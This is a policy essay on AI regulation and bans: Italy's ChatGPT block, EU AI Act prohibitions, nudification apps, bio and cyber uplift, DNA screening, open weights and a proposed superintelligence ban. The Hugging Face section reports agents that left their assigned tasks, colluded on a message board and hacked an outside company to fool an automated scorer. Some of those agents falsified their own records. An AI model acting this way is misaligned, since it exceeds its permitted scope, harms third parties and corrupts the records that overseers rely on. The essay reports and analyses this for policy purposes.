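On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after changing its practices in response to the order. It explained its use of data more fully, gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

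In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers' output. They followed about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured how activity in Italy changed when the block began, then subtracted the change in the other two countries to cancel out anything that affected all three, such as the approach of Easter. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day fell by about half, from a base of 2.4 percent, over the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

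*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study that replaced the first, did not reproduce the alarming figure. It compared more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain and used broader measures of output.

| Change in Italy after the block, in percentage points (average level in brackets) | All | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
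| Chance of recording any output that day | +0.6 (23.1%) | +1.9 (23.4%) | −0.8 (22.9%) |
| Chance of closing an issue, such as a reported bug | −0.5 (1.4%) | −0.2 (0.9%) | −0.8 (2.0%) |
| Acceptance rate of proposed code changes, averaged over all days | +0.5 (3.6%) | +1.2 (2.6%) | −0.3 (4.7%) |

Less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners could not spot the mistakes in its code, though they admit that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. They tested so many outcomes that some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the only result in the table that remained significant at the 5 percent level was the rise in beginners' accepted changes. The study covers four working days and a chatbot far weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide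 to the effects of a similar block now.

Italy's block is better evidence on evasion. Many Italians looked for a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, an index of Google searches about VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 percent. A search does not prove that someone got through, and some employers forbid these tools on work computers. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology but was not blocked.

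People have evaded longer restrictions too. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy searched scientific preprints for word choices typical of early ChatGPT, such as "delve". They estimated that about one preprint in eight showed signs of ChatGPT use by August 2023, and that the share was higher in countries where OpenAI offered no service, such as China and Russia. Scientists who publish in English have the skill and a strong reason to get round a block, so use may have fallen much more among the general public than among scientists.

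In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer had told the regulator that European law did not apply to the company. The Garante could act against the company's own service, but because DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, Italians could still run a copy of the model or use one through another firm.

### The EU's list of prohibited practices

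The EU's AI Act has prohibited a list of practices since 2 February 2025, as a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, sets out. The original list covers AI that:

- manipulates people covertly or deceptively into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploits someone's age, disability or poverty in the same way
- scores people on their social behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result
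- predicts from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime
- builds face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- reads emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- infers race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from people's bodies or faces
- identifies people in public places in real time for the police, except in cases such as a search for a missing person or a terrorist threat

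The AI bans already in force mostly prohibit particular uses, and small differences in setting determine whether they apply. Software that reads emotions is illegal in an office but may be legal in a shop. The ban on manipulation depends on significant harm, so a regulator has to show how the system affected, or was likely to affect, people's decisions. That takes much more evidence than Norway needed to identify a slot machine in a grocery shop.

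A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. Fines have been legally possible since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and the national authorities did not begin enforcing the Act until 2 August 2026, 18 months after the first bans applied.

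Some countries were still not ready by 2 December 2026. Austria had not named a responsible authority, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026). Germany gave the job to its telecommunications and energy regulator, which received more than 40 new posts.

Rules are harder to enforce against foreign companies than domestic ones, as the case of the American firm Clearview AI shows. Clearview built a face database from pictures on the internet, and in 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million under privacy law that predates the AI Act. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it, and France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not complied. The AI Act bans such databases and allows larger fines, but it does not make fines easier to collect from a company with no presence in the EU.

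### The ban on nudification apps

Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that nudification apps had spread for years and become simple enough for children to use. They drew the most attention in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made a great many sexualised images of real people, including children. *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports that the EU agreed to ban the apps that May, after global outrage over those images.

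Negotiators attached the ban on nudification apps to a package of amendments that mainly gave industry more time to comply with other parts of the AI Act. The package moved quickly for the EU, going from proposal to publication in eight months (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026). The ban had very little effect on lawful users, so few people had a reason to oppose it. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, the negotiator Michael McNamara said the apps' purpose was to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women.

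The AI Act text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Consent must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A parallel clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

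The rule treats the people involved differently:

- **Makers** may not sell apps built for this purpose, and may sell general image generators only with safeguards. OpenAI and Google block requests for such images, though Köver notes that users have found ways round the blocks.
- **Professional users** break the rule if they use a system to make such images, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The AI Act's duties on users generally exempt purely personal activity, so a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph will probably answer to criminal law instead. A separate EU directive requires every member state to criminalise making and publishing such images by June 2027.
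- **App stores and search engines** come under another law, the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading.

Open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion were the hardest case, because users can remove the safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned that holding the original developer liable for every misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it. Under the new rules, Köver explains, a person who deliberately removes the safeguards has made a new system and is responsible for it. That is fair to the developer, but regulators now have to find whoever altered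 the model.

### The first day of the ban

Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still open to visitors from Germany and Italy on 2 December, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most relied on users ticking a box to confirm they had consent.

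To avoid undressing a real person, the testers uploaded a realistic picture of someone who does not exist. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This suggests weak safeguards but does not prove a breach, because the law protects identifiable people and a site could in theory recognise real faces and refuse them. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either to see how the sites process pictures or to have a lawful way to test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

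NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that the only site that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law. That fits the idea that a ban works best on operators within a regulator's reach, but one site is weak evidence. Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the analysis, although anyone could check its main finding by opening the sites. The first day is too soon to judge the ban fairly, and a better test will be whether European visits fall below the October level over the next few months.

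Regulators do have some ways to put pressure on these sites. Mantzarlis found that the sites depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent the photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Removing one model would achieve little because a site can switch to another, but a site that loses its hosting, advertising and payments would find it harder to attract customers.

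Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to legally require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Their headline figure, that one in six women members is affected, needs some care because they found manipulated images on display of only eight members. Many of the others appeared in leftover search results or on pages that placed a link to a nudification app beside the politician's portrait.

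### Banning the tool or removing the picture

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether a camera or an AI system made it. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Act does not ban the sale of tools that make these images.

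Britain has gone further in targeting people who make sexual deepfakes. A 2025 law made it a crime to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to, even if nobody shares it. In December 2025 the government said it would also criminalise creating and supplying nudification tools. Shultz and colleagues report that British rules now set a 48-hour removal deadline too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

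A removal rule is easier to enforce than a ban on tools, because the platform is usually a known company and officials can see the picture. It also works whichever model made the picture. But it applies only after publication, and the victim has to find the image and report it, perhaps on many sites. It does nothing about a picture that classmates share privately. The deadline also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful images without checking, since the American law protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

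The EU's ban can prevent the picture from being made if regulators can enforce it against the toolmaker. Each of the two approaches covers cases the other misses, so a country loses little by adopting both. No researcher has yet compared how many people each one protects.

### Who would notice a breach

Nudification sites are at least easy to find. More than half of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected do not specify who should detect violations. Most of the others rely on the regulated company to monitor itself. Only 14 percent of the prohibitions that mention detection, or about eight of the 127, name an outside monitor, such as the ministry buying a system in Japan or sector regulators and the police in Taiwan.

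The strictest rules were the least likely to specify how breaches would be detected. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 named no method. Many are in criminal codes, where this is less worrying because laws against theft don't name one either and rely on police and victims to detect the crime. The gap matters more when a breach has no immediate victim, as when a developer trains a model with a forbidden ability. About half of the use bans named a detection mechanism, compared with two-fifths of the capability bans, although capability bans need testing far more.

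Few of the bans dealt with the most serious risks. Schwab and colleagues found one civilian rule on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking, though ordinary laws against hacking and poison gas apply whatever tool a criminal uses. Surveillance received much more attention because legislators could already use privacy law as a model.

Governments also describe loss of control, meaning AI that people cannot reliably correct or stop, in incompatible ways, so a model could satisfy one government's rules and break another's. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and an off switch. India wants human approval for critical actions, and an EU code commits developers not to proceed when the risk is too high.

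Testing models before release could settle some of these questions. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

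## AI help with weapons and hacking

Making a biological weapon and breaking into a hospital's network are already crimes, but governments still have to decide whether to ban AI systems that could help with either. The nine conditions for bans lead to different conclusions about the two abilities, because hardly anyone wants a biological weapon, while almost every organisation needs to find security flaws in its own software.

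### How much models help a weapon maker

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the extra help a model gives someone who already has a search engine. The comparison matters because textbooks and papers already describe much of the science behind weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The team randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best AI models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the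 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. The difference was clearer in partial progress, where the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and finished growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though that interval (0.74 to 2.62) also includes no effect.

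This small benefit has two possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on manual skill and judgement that text cannot supply, in which case the barrier will last. Or the 2025 models may have given bad advice, in which case better models may help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the trial's transcripts and found that the models were often wrong, while 2026 models gave more accurate advice. That doesn't prove that novices would now succeed, but it makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models.

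AI already helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Models working alone often did better than the novices using AI, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

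The remaining protection is the difficulty of laboratory work, and scientists disagree about how strong that protection is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In the 2025 trial, however, about 94 percent of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

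Developers publish their own judgements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that no participant in a planning trial produced a plan that experts rated both credible and heavily dependent on the model's help. In the later system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

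MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, notes that Anthropic now treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training. The company does this as a precaution, based on tests, because nobody has measured how often such help would lead to a working weapon. MCNAIR wants outsiders to help design new tests and make their own assessments.

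### Would a ban on weapons help work?

Two of the three conditions for a justified ban clearly hold, because nobody can recall a contagious germ once it is released, and warnings do not restrain a person who intends to kill.

It is less clear that lawful users have an adequate alternative, since vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge. Anthropic's safeguards give some idea of what these users could lose. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the safeguards sent users to an older model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. IntuitionLabs describes the same arrangement for the later Fable 5.1, with the unrestricted version open only to vetted organisations. A student probably loses little by getting the older model's answer, but a laboratory designing a new treatment may lose a lot.

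A ban on an AI capability is harder to define than Sri Lanka's ban on three pesticides. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a fairly exact test. A model exceeds the threshold if it gives an attacker more ability than other public resources do, in scenarios with at least 100 casualties.

The baseline in this definition shifts as public resources improve. Once somebody publishes a model, the help it gives becomes part of the baseline, and the next model adds little to it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the added risk of releasing Beam by testing whether it helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. This comparison is sensible for one release, but ten developers could each add a little help and pass the test while the total help available grew a great deal.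 A legal limit would therefore need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet and no AI.

Most of the conditions for an effective ban look better here. Few people want to make such a weapon, so a ban would not create a large illegal market. The substitutes, such as search engines and older models, are less useful to an attacker. There are few frontier developers, and those that run models on their own servers can see what users ask. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research with weapons potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them even though no law required it to.

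Foreign cooperation is the weakest condition. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, unlike the chemical weapons treaty. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis finding that controls on information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which other countries have to deter.

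Restricted access fits these facts better than a ban on any model with enough biological knowledge to be dangerous. The public can use a model that refuses the riskiest requests, while approved laboratories get fuller help. But vetting by qualifications alone could fail to screen out the people who would gain most from that help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, since they ask better questions and spot bad answers. The users in Anthropic's five cases were scientists too. Vetting therefore has to examine what applicants plan to do and continue monitoring them after approval.

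The case for a ban on chemical weapons help is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that researchers got a drug discovery AI to propose 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Making any of them would still take ingredients and a laboratory, which the Chemical Weapons Convention and national rules on ingredients already cover. The article also reports that many scientists think current measures are enough.

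### Checking orders for DNA

Biology has a physical step that governments can control in a similar way. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, who build it from a sequence the customer sends. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of known germs and toxins, and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions or refuse the order.

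Screening doesn't restrict the AI model, so students and doctors can ask it about viruses as freely as before. It also works regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. Among the older controls, it most resembles the EU's rules on explosives ingredients.

Screening in the United States is largely voluntary. A 2024 federal framework directed government-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* still called for mandatory participation in August 2026. Britain also relies on voluntary guidance, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

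The main American proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department write the rules. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers, undergo audits and support a way of detecting suspicious patterns of orders while protecting customers' privacy. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.

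The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the Cotton-Klobuchar bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers, so a buyer could not lawfully avoid screening by ordering from abroad. A rival bill is narrower and relies on technical standards. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill went to committee and, like the pending AI bills, will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

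Screening has unusually broad support. Heal Security's *Open Letter* reproduces a June 2026 call for compulsory screening, backed by people ranging from the heads of major AI companies to AI sceptics. AI developers have an interest in a rule that places the duty on DNA suppliers instead of on them. Their interest doesn't make the rule bad, but it may help explain why the rule has met less resistance than limits on models.

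As with nerve agents and legal highs, checks against a list can miss dangers that don't resemble known ones. The Scientist warns that AI makes it easier to design sequences unlike anything in nature, so suppliers will have to judge what a sequence does as well as what it looks like. Even so, a lone attacker would have to get past the laboratory, the supplier and the model's safeguards, so nobody has to rely on just one of them.

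### What the hacking tests found

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network has stronger defences and, unlike the old one, no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

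| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked out what might be wrong with the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the hacking ability of both models.

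Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasizes the test's limits. AISI had switched the safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face the safeguards, and a bank would probably have staff looking for intruders. But a small firm or local hospital may have nobody watching at night, so the test is more realistic for them.

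Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began an exercise in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what went wrong. It was written by two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

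OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of them, mostly those whose tasks were accidentally impossible, looked for a way to cheat and found traces of the others. About 1,200 agents ended up on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent began assigning work to hundreds of others. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

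The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden codes, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, no such check existed. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool the check. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

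METR had better access than outsiders usually get, including more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope and provided the computing credits, though METR took no payment. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

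Laws against hacking are use bans, and they generally punish people who break in on purpose. That leaves a gap for incidents like this one, in which nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A rule that covers such cases has to apply to the developer, whether through liability, as in California's lawsuit, or through safety standards for testing.

The break-in also shows how hard a breach can be to detect. Some agents worked on ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained small successful falsifications. A regulator that relied on a developer's logs would need a second record that the agents could not access.

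### Why defenders need the same ability

Two conditions for a justified ban hold for hacking as well as for weapons, because both can do severe harm and careless or criminal users will not restrain themselves. The third condition does not hold for hacking, because defenders have to search for the same flaws as attackers.

Defenders already depend on AI to find and fix software flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand in the previous month. A ban on AI that can find such flaws would leave them open to anyone who ignored the ban.

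The opposing argument is that AI helps attackers more than defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can try something, fail and try again. A hospital that lets an agent change its systems must keep patients' records available, and it may take weeks to test a repair for a flaw that an attacker can exploit within hours.

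For months the evidence suggested that defenders were ahead, because software makers were issuing repairs at record rates and officials saw no matching rise in attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used known weaknesses and tools that typical criminals already had, but worked faster and more cheaply. The NCSC attributed much of the fall in cost to attack software combined with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

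Those details weaken the case for a capability ban on frontier models. Demand is strong because hacking pays, as selling liquor did under Prohibition. Criminals already have substitutes, and many of them live in countries that will not prosecute them. A regulator could at least define the ability with a test such as Zero Energy, but that test took five months to build and stopped being useful almost immediately. OpenAI has also already released GPT-6.2 Astra.

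The existing criminal ban on use is worth keeping because it punishes harmful conduct without restricting defenders, though it is rarely enforced against gangs abroad. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which criminal law does not, and its value depends on how long that head start lasts.

### When anyone can download the model

Restricted access works only until a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards by further training, and nobody can recall the copies, as with encryption software.

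How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. AISI measures the gap in hacking ability, and so does the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. Epoch AI also tracks general ability. FutureSearch cites an estimate of a longer gap from CAISI, the US government's testing body.

| Estimate | What testers compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
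| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on less public tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's July comparison also included DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the testers disagree about the same model. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which would make the gap look smaller on those tests than on private ones.

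Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a gap of six or seven months means a closed model could handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as an open model could. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap holds, an open model with similar hacking ability will appear in May or June 2027. AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability.

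A ban on publishing model weights would remove the benefits of openness. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt the models and collaborate more easily. A hospital can search its network for flaws without sending its plans to another company, and a volunteer can still check a program after a developer refuses them vetted access. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and customers depend less on a few large firms.

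Developers might keep many of these benefits by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI tested this on open protein models and found that it removed the dangerous ability without much damage to their other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training by a user. The method suits biology because developers can identify some of the dangerous material. It would be much harder to teach a model to write good software without also teaching it how software fails.

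A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would have to cover the countries that publish them. Most leading open models now come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, so an American or European ban would bind few of the relevant firms. It would also deprive researchers of domestic open models while foreign ones remained available. China's top intelligence official has voiced concerns about AI and hacking, and an agreement among the few countries with frontier developers is conceivable, but none exists.

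A ban or a restriction on closed models can mainly delay attackers' access, in which case its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose unrestricted access to a new hacking ability causes $50 million of damage a month until defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, which takes them ten months. If everyone gets it at once, the damage is $500 million. If defenders get it six months before attackers do, only four months of repairs remain when attackers get it, and the damage falls to $200 million. If defenders do nothing in those six months, the restriction only postpones the $500 million.

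The same reasoning applies to biology, but defences take longer to build. A software company can fix a flaw in days, while vaccines and compulsory DNA screening take years. Those physical defences would still work after a model was published and its safeguards removed. A restriction that delays weapons help by six months is therefore more useful if Congress uses the time to pass a screening law.

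## The proposed ban on superintelligence

Limits on AI help with weapons or hacking each address one ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw a general level of ability, plus several abilities that might lead to it. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January with the other pending AI bills. Its wording still matters because Casar wants the next Congress to pass part of it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with the same aim.

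### What the bill would outlaw

The text defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' earlier outline, dated 3 September, also covered systems that only match human performance.

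Other parts of the bill apply to systems well short of superintelligence.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that meet either definition | Nobody may build or deploy one, permanently |
| Ban on precursors | Any system with even one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy one, even inside a company |
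| Pause | Advanced AI, trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Work stops at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Charters | Companies that build or sell advanced AI after the pause | A company needs a federal charter, must submit plans before development and needs approval before public release |

People who break these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying one would be hard once copies had spread.

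Ending the pause depends partly on the department being fully staffed. Few agencies are, and a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

### Does it cover today's models?

The precursor traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions, and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

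*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that this wording outlaws the leading models already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are banned traits. The hacking tests support the first claim, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's hardest network in every completed run. A model that plays poker well can also deceive humans, which is another banned trait.

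AI may soon meet the main definition too. Axios noted that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, AI roughly equal to a human. Superintelligence is a higher level, but "most domains or tasks" could mean a comparison with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how human work is divided into tasks.

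Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right that the pause would not cover all AI, since it does not apply to smaller models. But the precursor ban depends on a model's traits, and a small model could have one of them.

The vagueness of "could lead to" matters more because the penalties are criminal. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk. Judging what "could lead to" superintelligence is harder. Defenders can reply that the six traits give the phrase some definite meaning, and that a law about something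 nobody has built has to refer to possibilities.

Reason points out that the penalties also cover reckless violations, in which someone knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. The bill's sponsors say that current models have two of the traits, so a developer could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

### Recursive self-improvement as a crime

Casar's narrower idea is to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In November he called a "skinny bill" on this a priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. The existing bill is a poor model for one because, according to Reason, it mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

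AI already does some of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

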